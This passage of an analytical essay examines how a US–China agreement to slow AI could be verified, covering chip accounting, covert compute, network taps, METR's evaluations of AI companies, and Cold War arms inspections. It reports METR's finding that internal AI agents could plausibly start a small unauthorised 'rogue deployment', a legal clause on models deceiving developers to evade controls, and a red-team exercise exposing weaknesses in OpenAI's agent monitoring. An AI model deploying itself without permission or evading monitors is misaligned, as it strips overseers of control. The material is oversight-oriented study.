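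If the agreement collapsed, the follower would resume the race with the leader's methods, and a covert project could use them before then. Lost secrets would therefore make little difference only if the agreement lasted and neither side had many hidden chips.

### Counting the chips

Few companies can design leading AI chips, and few factories can make them. *Introducing Plan A* names Nvidia and Huawei as designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China as manufacturers. Auditors could count the chips leaving each factory and follow them to licensed customers. They would then compare the total with the number inspectors found in declared data centres. Satellite images and electricity records would help them look for undeclared data centres.

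Auditors would depend on customer records for chips sold before an agreement. The task is more manageable because about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that a government could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about Plan A. MIRI's draft would add compulsory reporting, rewards for whistleblowers, and challenge inspections, in which inspectors choose a suspicious site and demand to see it.

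Efforts to detect smuggling give some idea of how chip accounting works in practice. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The difference raised the suspicion that about 50,000 were missing, but it did not show where they had gone.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much AI computing power was smuggled into China through 2025. Public allegations covered chips with the computing power of nearly 300,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI guessed that investigators had detected about a quarter of all smuggling, and adjusted for false allegations and chips that never arrived. It made a second estimate from the number of dealers in China's grey market and how much each sold. Combining the two gave a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents,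 with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's.

Some of these routes are still open. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found in September that restricted chips were still reaching China, including through university purchases and shipments via South-East Asia.

An agreement should work better than export controls, because it would require China to admit inspectors, whereas China has had no duty to help enforce the controls. But the smuggled chips are the ones missing from American records, so a Chinese government that wanted a covert project would probably start with them.

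Another problem is that American sales records don't cover chips made in China. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, describes a plan for a national network of data centres with 80% domestic chips by 2028, though local production may not be able to keep up. Foreign auditors could count future production at the factory gate, but for past production they would have to rely on Chinese records, much as nuclear inspectors rely on a country's own records of its old stocks. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds outside estimates so variable that it recommends that the US government monitor cloud companies more closely.

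### What 300,000 missing chips could do

Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips, each as powerful as an H100. Epoch AI's figures imply that the true stock at the end of 2025 was about 22 million H100 equivalents. Plan A estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. In this example, they would find 19.7 million and miss 300,000.

Tracing 98.5% of the world's chips could still leave enough for a serious AI developer. The missing chips would amount to about 300,000 H100 equivalents, nearly half of what xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that 27 million H100 equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) in 100 days. In proportion, 300,000 could perform about 3.3 × 10²⁷. That is more than 800 times the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning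 model of January 2025, which MIRI's draft estimates at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using 300,000 H100s secretly would be difficult. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 420 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. A government could make them much less conspicuous by dividing them among 100 buildings using about 4 megawatts each, but training works best when chips can exchange enormous amounts of data quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest training run so far to use widely separated chips reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. It also reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could arrange in secret.

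### How large a covert project might be

The AI Futures Project has made its own estimate of how much AI compute China could hide. A commenter quotes it beneath *Additional research for Plan A*, a post the project published the day after the plan. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently and that China starts diverting chips, also competently, a year before the deal. The team is 80% confident that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Its median estimate is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection.

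These figures only make sense if the world has far more chips by the time of the deal. If it had 300 million H100 equivalents, for example, 1.5 million would be 0.5% of them. That is a smaller share than the 1.5% in the last example but five times as many chips, so a percentage alone is a poor guide to what a covert project could train.

The share matters more under Plan A than it would under a ban on AI development. Plan A lets declared projects keep advancing, so a hidden project has to catch up with rivals that are still improving. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander reports the team's calculation that even a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Under a ban, the declared projects would stop advancing, and a covert project could overtake them with far fewer chips.

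All of this rests heavily on judgement. *Additional research for Plan A* describes its model of covert projects as a best guess, and says that team members had different intuitions and are still very uncertain. The smuggling figures are a reason to take the upper half of the team's range seriously. If about 3% of the world's compute was smuggled into China despite American controls, hiding 1.4% with the Chinese state's help does not seem far-fetched, even with inspectors in the country.

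### Checking what declared chips are doing

A government could also cheat by telling inspectors that a data centre was serving customers when it was really training a new model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification that could catch this, three based on technology and three on people. The layers are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so smaller users could be left alone. The table adds inspectors, chip records and satellite data to the six.

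| Method | What it can detect | What it reveals to a rival | How it might fail | Does it exist now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in laboratories | Forbidden research or training at known sites | Possibly almost everything | Staff hide the work, or there are too many records to check | It could start soon after an agreement |
| Chip production and sales records | Missing chips | How many chips each side has | Smuggling; false records of past production | Partly; auditors would need access in both countries |
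| Satellite and electricity data | Large undeclared sites | Their location and rough size | Small or disguised sites | Yes |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has been running | Little, if the checks are confidential | A manufacturer or owner tampers with the chip | Basic features do; reliable checks need more research |
| Network taps | Data traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Little, if the checks are confidential | Someone compromises the taps or bypasses them | The strongest versions need new hardware |
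| Power meters and other sensors | Computation missing from the declared total | How busy the site is | The owner disguises one kind of work as another | No; both analysis and equipment need work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation a witness knows about | What the witness reports | Few people know, and they stay loyal | Nearly ready |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | What staff disclose | People lie well | Nearly ready |
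| National intelligence | Any violation, including secret sites | Whatever spies find | Deception; other countries can't check the evidence | Yes |

Chips with the right security features could record everything they run, which would leave the least room for error. But neither country would trust a record from the other's chips unless it knew that the manufacturer had not built in a way to falsify it. Insecure chips might need replacing, which would be slow and very expensive.

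A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable, and engineers could add some versions to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a group of chips and the outside world. The taps would compute a hash of the data, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. An auditor could later pick a hash and demand the matching data, which the owner would send to a secure facility for checking. The owner could not substitute an innocent file, because its hash would not match.

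Inspectors would not have to check much of the data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, recommends taking random samples and examining them in rooms with no outside connection. Suppose inspectors check one record in every thousand. If the owner has falsified n records, the chance of picking at least one of them is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

Inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one false record if there were 1,000, and a more than 99% chance if there were 5,000. A forbidden training run lasting months would probably need far more than 5,000, so inspectors would almost certainly pick one. They would still have to recognise it as false, for instance by re-running the declared work on trusted machines.

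Inspectors can use power meters to check the total computation a data centre declares. If it used enough electricity for 100 units of computation but declared only 80, inspectors would ask about the other 20. The owner might blame inefficient software, so inspectors would need a good estimate of how much power each kind of work should take. Baker and colleagues list making such estimates among the unsolved problems.

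A full version of any one layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, and several together would make cheating much harder. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all three technical layers until research has progressed substantially. The layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but nobody knows how much, because it depends on how many people know a secret and how well they keep it.

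*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) finds workable ways to verify international agreements on AI, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. However, it argues that a detailed agreement on AI in weapons and other mobile devices would face severe political obstacles. Data-centre monitoring could show that a country had not trained a forbidden model, but it could not show how the country's drones were using a permitted one.

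Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring itself could leak secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power. They are especially cautious about devices that can shut chips down as well as monitor them, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty combines most of these methods to enforce something close to a halt. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low, since even DeepSeek-R1 took four times as much compute to train. MIRI's researchers set it low as a precaution, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

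The draft also bans groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. At the rate implied by Epoch AI's figures, they would need about 18 months to reach the upper limit but less than six days to reach the lower one. The rule would therefore slow secret runs above the upper limit for anyone with a single small group of chips, but would do much less to enforce the lower limit. A government with 300,000 hidden chips working together could pass the upper limit in about 45 minutes.

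MIRI's plan depends on finding nearly all the chips. Intelligence agencies and police in the participating countries would work together to locate them. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could also run its own checks. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

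### Inspectors now or privacy first

AI Frontiers argues that governments could start with inspectors immediately and use the delay this creates to develop better technology. Others doubt that governments would let foreign inspectors see so much. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative say that an ideal system would prove compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets, and that a scheme suitable for traffic statistics might be impractical for state secrets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* argues that verification technology would let both countries slow down without naive trust. Amodo tests such technology, so it knows the practical difficulties but also has an interest in the answer.

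Monitoring devices may be ready fairly soon. Alexander reports that Plan A's technology would take one or two years to prepare. According to the interview summary, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. These estimates come from supporters of the plan. Baker and colleagues list many unsolved problems, which suggests that making the devices safe from a hostile state could take longer.

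How much inspectors have to see depends partly on the rule. Lifland and colleagues suggest a temporary rule that American companies must use all their compute to serve customers. To check this, inspectors would need only to confirm that the customers were real and that the company wasn't saving the answers to train its next model. They wouldn't have to understand any of the company's research. A rule that allowed safety research but not capabilities research would be much harder to check, because inspectors would have to read the research and judge what it was for.

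Lifland and colleagues think the United States could slow its own companies today with almost no preparation. A domestic slowdown is a much easier case, because American auditors would not take secrets home to a foreign government. Their view supports AI Frontiers' claim that inspectors can do the work, but not its claim that China and the United States would admit each other's inspectors.

A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, an online post about MIRI's monitoring design, suggests a compromise in which inspectors could start by checking inference and audit finished models until they had reliable ways to check training. This would expose less research, but an audit might come too late if a model was already dangerous during training.

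On the present evidence, AI Frontiers is right that two frightened governments could begin a crude pause with inspectors alone. But inspectors would be a poor basis for a long agreement under which each side kept doing valuable research. The leading side would lose more secrets each month and have a growing reason to limit what inspectors saw. Methods of checking that protect secrets would then be worth far more than they cost, so it makes sense to build them before anyone needs them.

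### How better algorithms weaken a chip count

Algorithmic progress makes a fixed number of missing chips more dangerous every year. Suppose algorithms become g times as efficient each year, and a covert project with 300,000 chips learns all the improvements. It will be able to do what 20 million chips can do today after t years, where:

t = ln(20,000,000 / 300,000) / ln(g)

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 300,000 chips match 20 million today |
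|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 16 years |
| 2 times | 6 years |
| 3 times | 4 years |
| 10 times | Less than 2 years |

Governments would have to keep the gain below about 52% a year to delay this for at least ten years. If efficiency doubled every year, 16 chips would be as useful after four years as 256 are today, so MIRI's cap would have to fall to one chip to stay equally strict.

Chips also improve, and Alexander expects that ordinary university equipment might eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI. At that point no agreement between distrustful countries could work, because anyone might be hiding a few small supercomputers. He thinks governments probably have a few decades at most before this happens, even with some cheap measures to slow it down.

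A sudden breakthrough would leave them much less time. The commenter who quoted the covert-project estimate assumes that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. An H100 can do at least as many, so with an algorithm as efficient as the brain, 1.5 million hidden chips could run more than a million human-level minds. Nobody has such an algorithm, and a participant in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* notes that there have been few dramatic improvements that work with far less than frontier compute. Another participant, in the discussion of *AI 2040*, guesses that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute, which a covert project would lack.

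MIRI's draft would restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. Inspectors in laboratories might be able to enforce the research restrictions at the big companies. But a researcher who tested a new idea on a few ordinary computers would escape both the chip count and the data-centre monitors, so enforcement would depend largely on colleagues willing to report the work.

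## What outside evaluators have been allowed to see

No AI company is publicly known to have let in inspectors from a rival country. But several American companies have let an American nonprofit examine their unreleased models, and laws in California and Europe require them to disclose some of their safety work. Transparency is much easier under these conditions, so whatever is hard to obtain here will probably be harder to obtain between rival governments.

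### What the law requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and take in more than $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code.

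| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework | Summaries of their framework and model reports, where needed |
| When they report incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who evaluates the models | The company, which must say how far outsiders took part | The company | The company, and under the code usually an independent evaluator too |
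| What stays secret | Trade secrets, security details and incident reports | Much the same | The full reports, which go only to the EU's AI Office |
| Who enforces the rules | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | A new state office and the attorney general, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations | The AI Office, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

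The public learns least about the models a company uses only for its own research, which are the ones that matter most in a race. California makes large developers send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of the danger from internal use, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see them.

The incident rules also have gaps. Most parts of California's definition of a critical safety incident require a death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably depend on a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That clause applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which a company's lawyers could dispute.

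California can penalise a company for breaking its own published framework, but the law doesn't provide for inspections to check compliance, so enforcement depends a lot on whistleblowers. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, though its power to fine these companies began only in August 2026.

### METR's assessment of four companies

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR far more than California's law required. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says each company provided access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning. Each also answered questions about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which non-public details could be published, and METR then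 wrote the public report.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small one but not make it very hard to stop. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months. The Hugging Face break-in that July makes the warning look sensible, although it wasn't quite a rogue deployment.

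The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this an improvement on some of its earlier agreements. The companies still kept a good deal of control. A company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information, so one that disliked what METR was finding could have left without the public knowing it had taken part. Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public detail, and METR mentioned such removals only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions.

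METR also admits to leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and to avoiding comparisons between companies. It says it depends on good working relationships with the companies. A reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". Leaving out comparisons may have had one benefit, since in Armstrong and colleagues' model, evenly matched rivals take more risks if they know they are evenly matched. But readers couldn't tell from the report which company was the most careless.

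Ajeya Cotra complained that METR had to justify each question in advance. This meant its evaluators could look into dangers they had already thought of, but were less likely to hear about ones that only an insider would know to mention.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its next big assessment, METR examined only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had given its own conclusion in a February risk report, and METR (2026) said publicly in May that the report did not adequately support it. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the risk.

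For the new assessment, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

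METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast scores on the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
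| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. The estimate was lower when METR included other developers, and METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The tests cover tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how well the results predict performance on messier work.

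The public could not have worked this out from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at released models could conclude that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same rate as before. The scores of unreleased models ruled that out. The result also surprised some specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A and had expected AI to speed up research by only 15–30% this year.

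METR was much less certain about the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that researchers also need compute to run experiments, and that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more of it. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to:

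(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If compute for experiments stayed the same, AI would have to multiply research labour by about 3.5 to double the rate of progress. If that compute doubled, doubling the labour would be enough, though doubling labour alone would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If he is right, a limit on research compute would slow companies more than METR's estimate suggests.

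### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't easily settle this dispute, because Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

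Anthropic's reason is credible, since a list of what holds back the leading company's research would be very useful to the company in second place. But a competitor deciding whether it needs to race would want to see the same evidence. Readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is a real improvement because METR does not profit from Anthropic's success. However, METR needs Anthropic's permission to return, and it acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down.

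Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about this. The check was a small part of the assessment, but it matters for restraint because one of the simplest ways to slow AI development is to spend less compute on capabilities research. Nobody could verify a promise to do that without knowing how the developer divides its compute.

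The assessment also showed how a company's public account can differ from its private one. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was probably too high, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

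The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy used a doubling as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Without an outsider who had read both versions, the public would not have known how close the decision was.

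### Permanent evaluators

In September, while METR was still at work, Amodei promised to make this sort of access permanent. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trained them.

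Anthropic announced the first arrangements on 15 October. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

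As written, these terms are much better than those of the November assessment, which let Anthropic remove anything non-public. But "information about the design of its models", read broadly, could still cover a lot of what Anthropic removed in November. METR's next assessment will show how much difference the new terms make in practice.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets this standard. Accenture, another evaluator Anthropic has chosen, is a harder case because it has a large business helping clients use Claude. The third evaluator is SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, whose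 policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that access was not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

Other companies have made less specific promises. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which a company could do without letting them work in its offices. Sam Altman had promised in September to admit evaluators to OpenAI, but a dispute soon arose there over how staff should deal with them.

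### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI did not say what the information was or who received it.

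The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

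The public can't tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to send and how to send it. OpenAI also has a legitimate reason to control its secrets, and no company would let every employee decide alone what to hand over.

Even so, the dismissals are bad for outside evaluation. Evaluators learn a lot from employees who volunteer information the evaluators didn't know to ask for, and employees will be less willing to do this after three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders. The researchers said they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had already made staff more reluctant to disagree openly. They urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

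California's law may not help in such a case, because it protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside their own company, but not to an outside nonprofit. Companies could reduce the problem by publishing rules on what staff may tell an evaluator. Anthropic says it encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. That is a good start, but a written protection against dismissal would help more.

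### A legal right to look inside

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would combine evaluator access with a power to restrain developers, which no voluntary arrangement has done.

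A law could fix some of the weaknesses in METR's agreements. It could stop companies from quietly leaving an assessment and give evaluators a legal right to figures on compute, so that a company could not later decide to withhold them. Government evaluators would also worry less about being invited back. But they might know less about AI than METR's staff do, and they could come under political pressure to be lenient with a national champion.

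As of 4 December, Congress had not passed any of the three major proposals on frontier AI: the SAFE AI Act, Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not start for another 18 months. If METR's estimate holds, Anthropic would make as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made in about three years at its old rate.

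Amodei also wants Congress to require embedded evaluators, one of five principles for legislation in his November essay. Congress could find out more about Anthropic without a new law. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, and thinks members should read METR's unredacted report.

### Whether access changed anything

The clearest change followed a three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, although METR has not verified this. The exercise did not slow OpenAI down, though it probably made the company safer.

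METR may also have influenced Anthropic. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. But Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what current ones had done, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose its risks. Amodei had already called for slower progress in September, before METR finished its assessment. METR's work may have contributed to the training delay he announced on 30 November, but no public evidence shows that it did.

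Publishing a company's rate of progress could also make its rivals hurry, as Ding's model predicts. METR told all of Anthropic's competitors that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

AI companies have been more willing to open their work to outsiders than to slow down. METR's assessment of the four companies ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. In the second week, while Anthropic was opening its records to outsiders, it withdrew its promise to pause because it had decided that it could not stop alone. In September, Anthropic again committed to working with outside evaluators immediately but left limits on speed to a wider agreement.

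But openness was easy to get partly because the companies set the terms. They could leave, remove details or cancel a line of inquiry, and they often held back the information a rival would need to verify that a company was keeping to a limit. So far, this record is evidence that companies will accept transparency before restraint, but much weaker evidence that they would accept enough transparency to enforce restraint.

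### Why a rival state would get less

METR is in some ways the ideal outsider to let in. It is in the same country as the companies it assesses, sells no competing product and does not answer to a foreign government. If it revealed a secret, it could be sued and would probably never work inside an AI company again. A Chinese inspector at Anthropic would have little to fear from American courts and might be under orders to take home whatever information he could. Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep information from other developers, and the inspector would be working for some of those developers.

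METR also relied on data that Anthropic supplied and on staff who were willing to talk, which is one reason such a small team could learn so much in eleven weeks. Inspectors who suspected a government of helping a company cheat would need many more people and could not trust the company's data.

No one has tried the arrangement on a similar scale in China either. The list of past evaluations that accompanies METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes most of the work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships with those companies. METR tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without the company's involvement, after the models had been released for anyone to download.

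## What past arms inspections show

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other, yet each let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile factories. Their treaties, and others on nuclear material, chemical weapons and germ weapons, show what inspectors can learn about a hostile government and how long inspection arrangements last.

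### Missile factories under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missile systems and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The complete ban made the inspectors' job easier, because finding one banned missile would prove a violation, whereas a numerical limit would have required them to count every missile.

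Under the INF Treaty, inspectors checked each side's initial declaration, watched the missiles being destroyed, and could visit declared sites at short notice. The treaty allowed 20 short-notice visits a year at first and 10 in its last years of inspections. Each side could also watch one factory in the other country around the clock for up to 13 years. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* describes thirty Soviet inspectors who moved to Utah and examined every vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile as it left the Hercules plant. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, a town near the Urals that had been closed to foreigners.

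The Votkinsk missile factory was hard to inspect because it had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. The Americans could measure the containers leaving it, X-ray them, and ask the Soviets to open a few each year, but they couldn't enter the factory. Even this limited access led to disputes, and in March 1990, while the two governments were arguing about how the X-ray machine should work, the Soviets shipped several missiles out over American objections.

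The inspectors never checked what happened to the warheads, since each country could remove them before destroying a missile. The treaty also did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft.

Inspections under the treaty ended on schedule in 2001. In the late 2000s, Russia began testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. It fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. American intelligence agencies concluded from the two sets of tests together that Russia had a mobile missile with a banned range. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* says the Obama administration raised the matter repeatedly from 2013, and Russia repeatedly denied violating the treaty. Russia later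 deployed several battalions with the missile, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

Inspectors at Votkinsk would probably have missed the 9M729 even if they had stayed, because a different company made it in a different city. Intelligence agencies did catch the violation, but six years of complaints did not reverse it.

### Counting warheads under New START

New START took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Twice a year they exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers. Every missile had its own identification number, and each country notified the other when it moved one or took it out of service. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

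Each country could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, their hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile. The hosts opened its nose and draped covers over the contents, so the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. If the hosts said that something under a cover was not a warhead, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

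These spot checks were a reasonable deterrent. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The inspections could reveal little about warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not limit. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that New START allowed fewer inspections than START I, its predecessor from the 1990s, and covered less. New START also dropped the permanent monitoring of missile factories. Wasil and colleagues suggest that this was because the monitoring was expensive and the two countries had come to trust each other more.

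The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections by mutual agreement in March 2020 because of Covid and never resumed them. Russia formally barred American inspectors in August 2022, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, including the data exchanges. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Putin's conditions for returning were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms talks, neither of which had anything to do with whether the inspections worked.

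Russia promised to stay within the limits anyway, but American estimates became less certain. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a 2024 US government report that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of that year. Inspections and fresh data might have settled whether it did. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. The United States never replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

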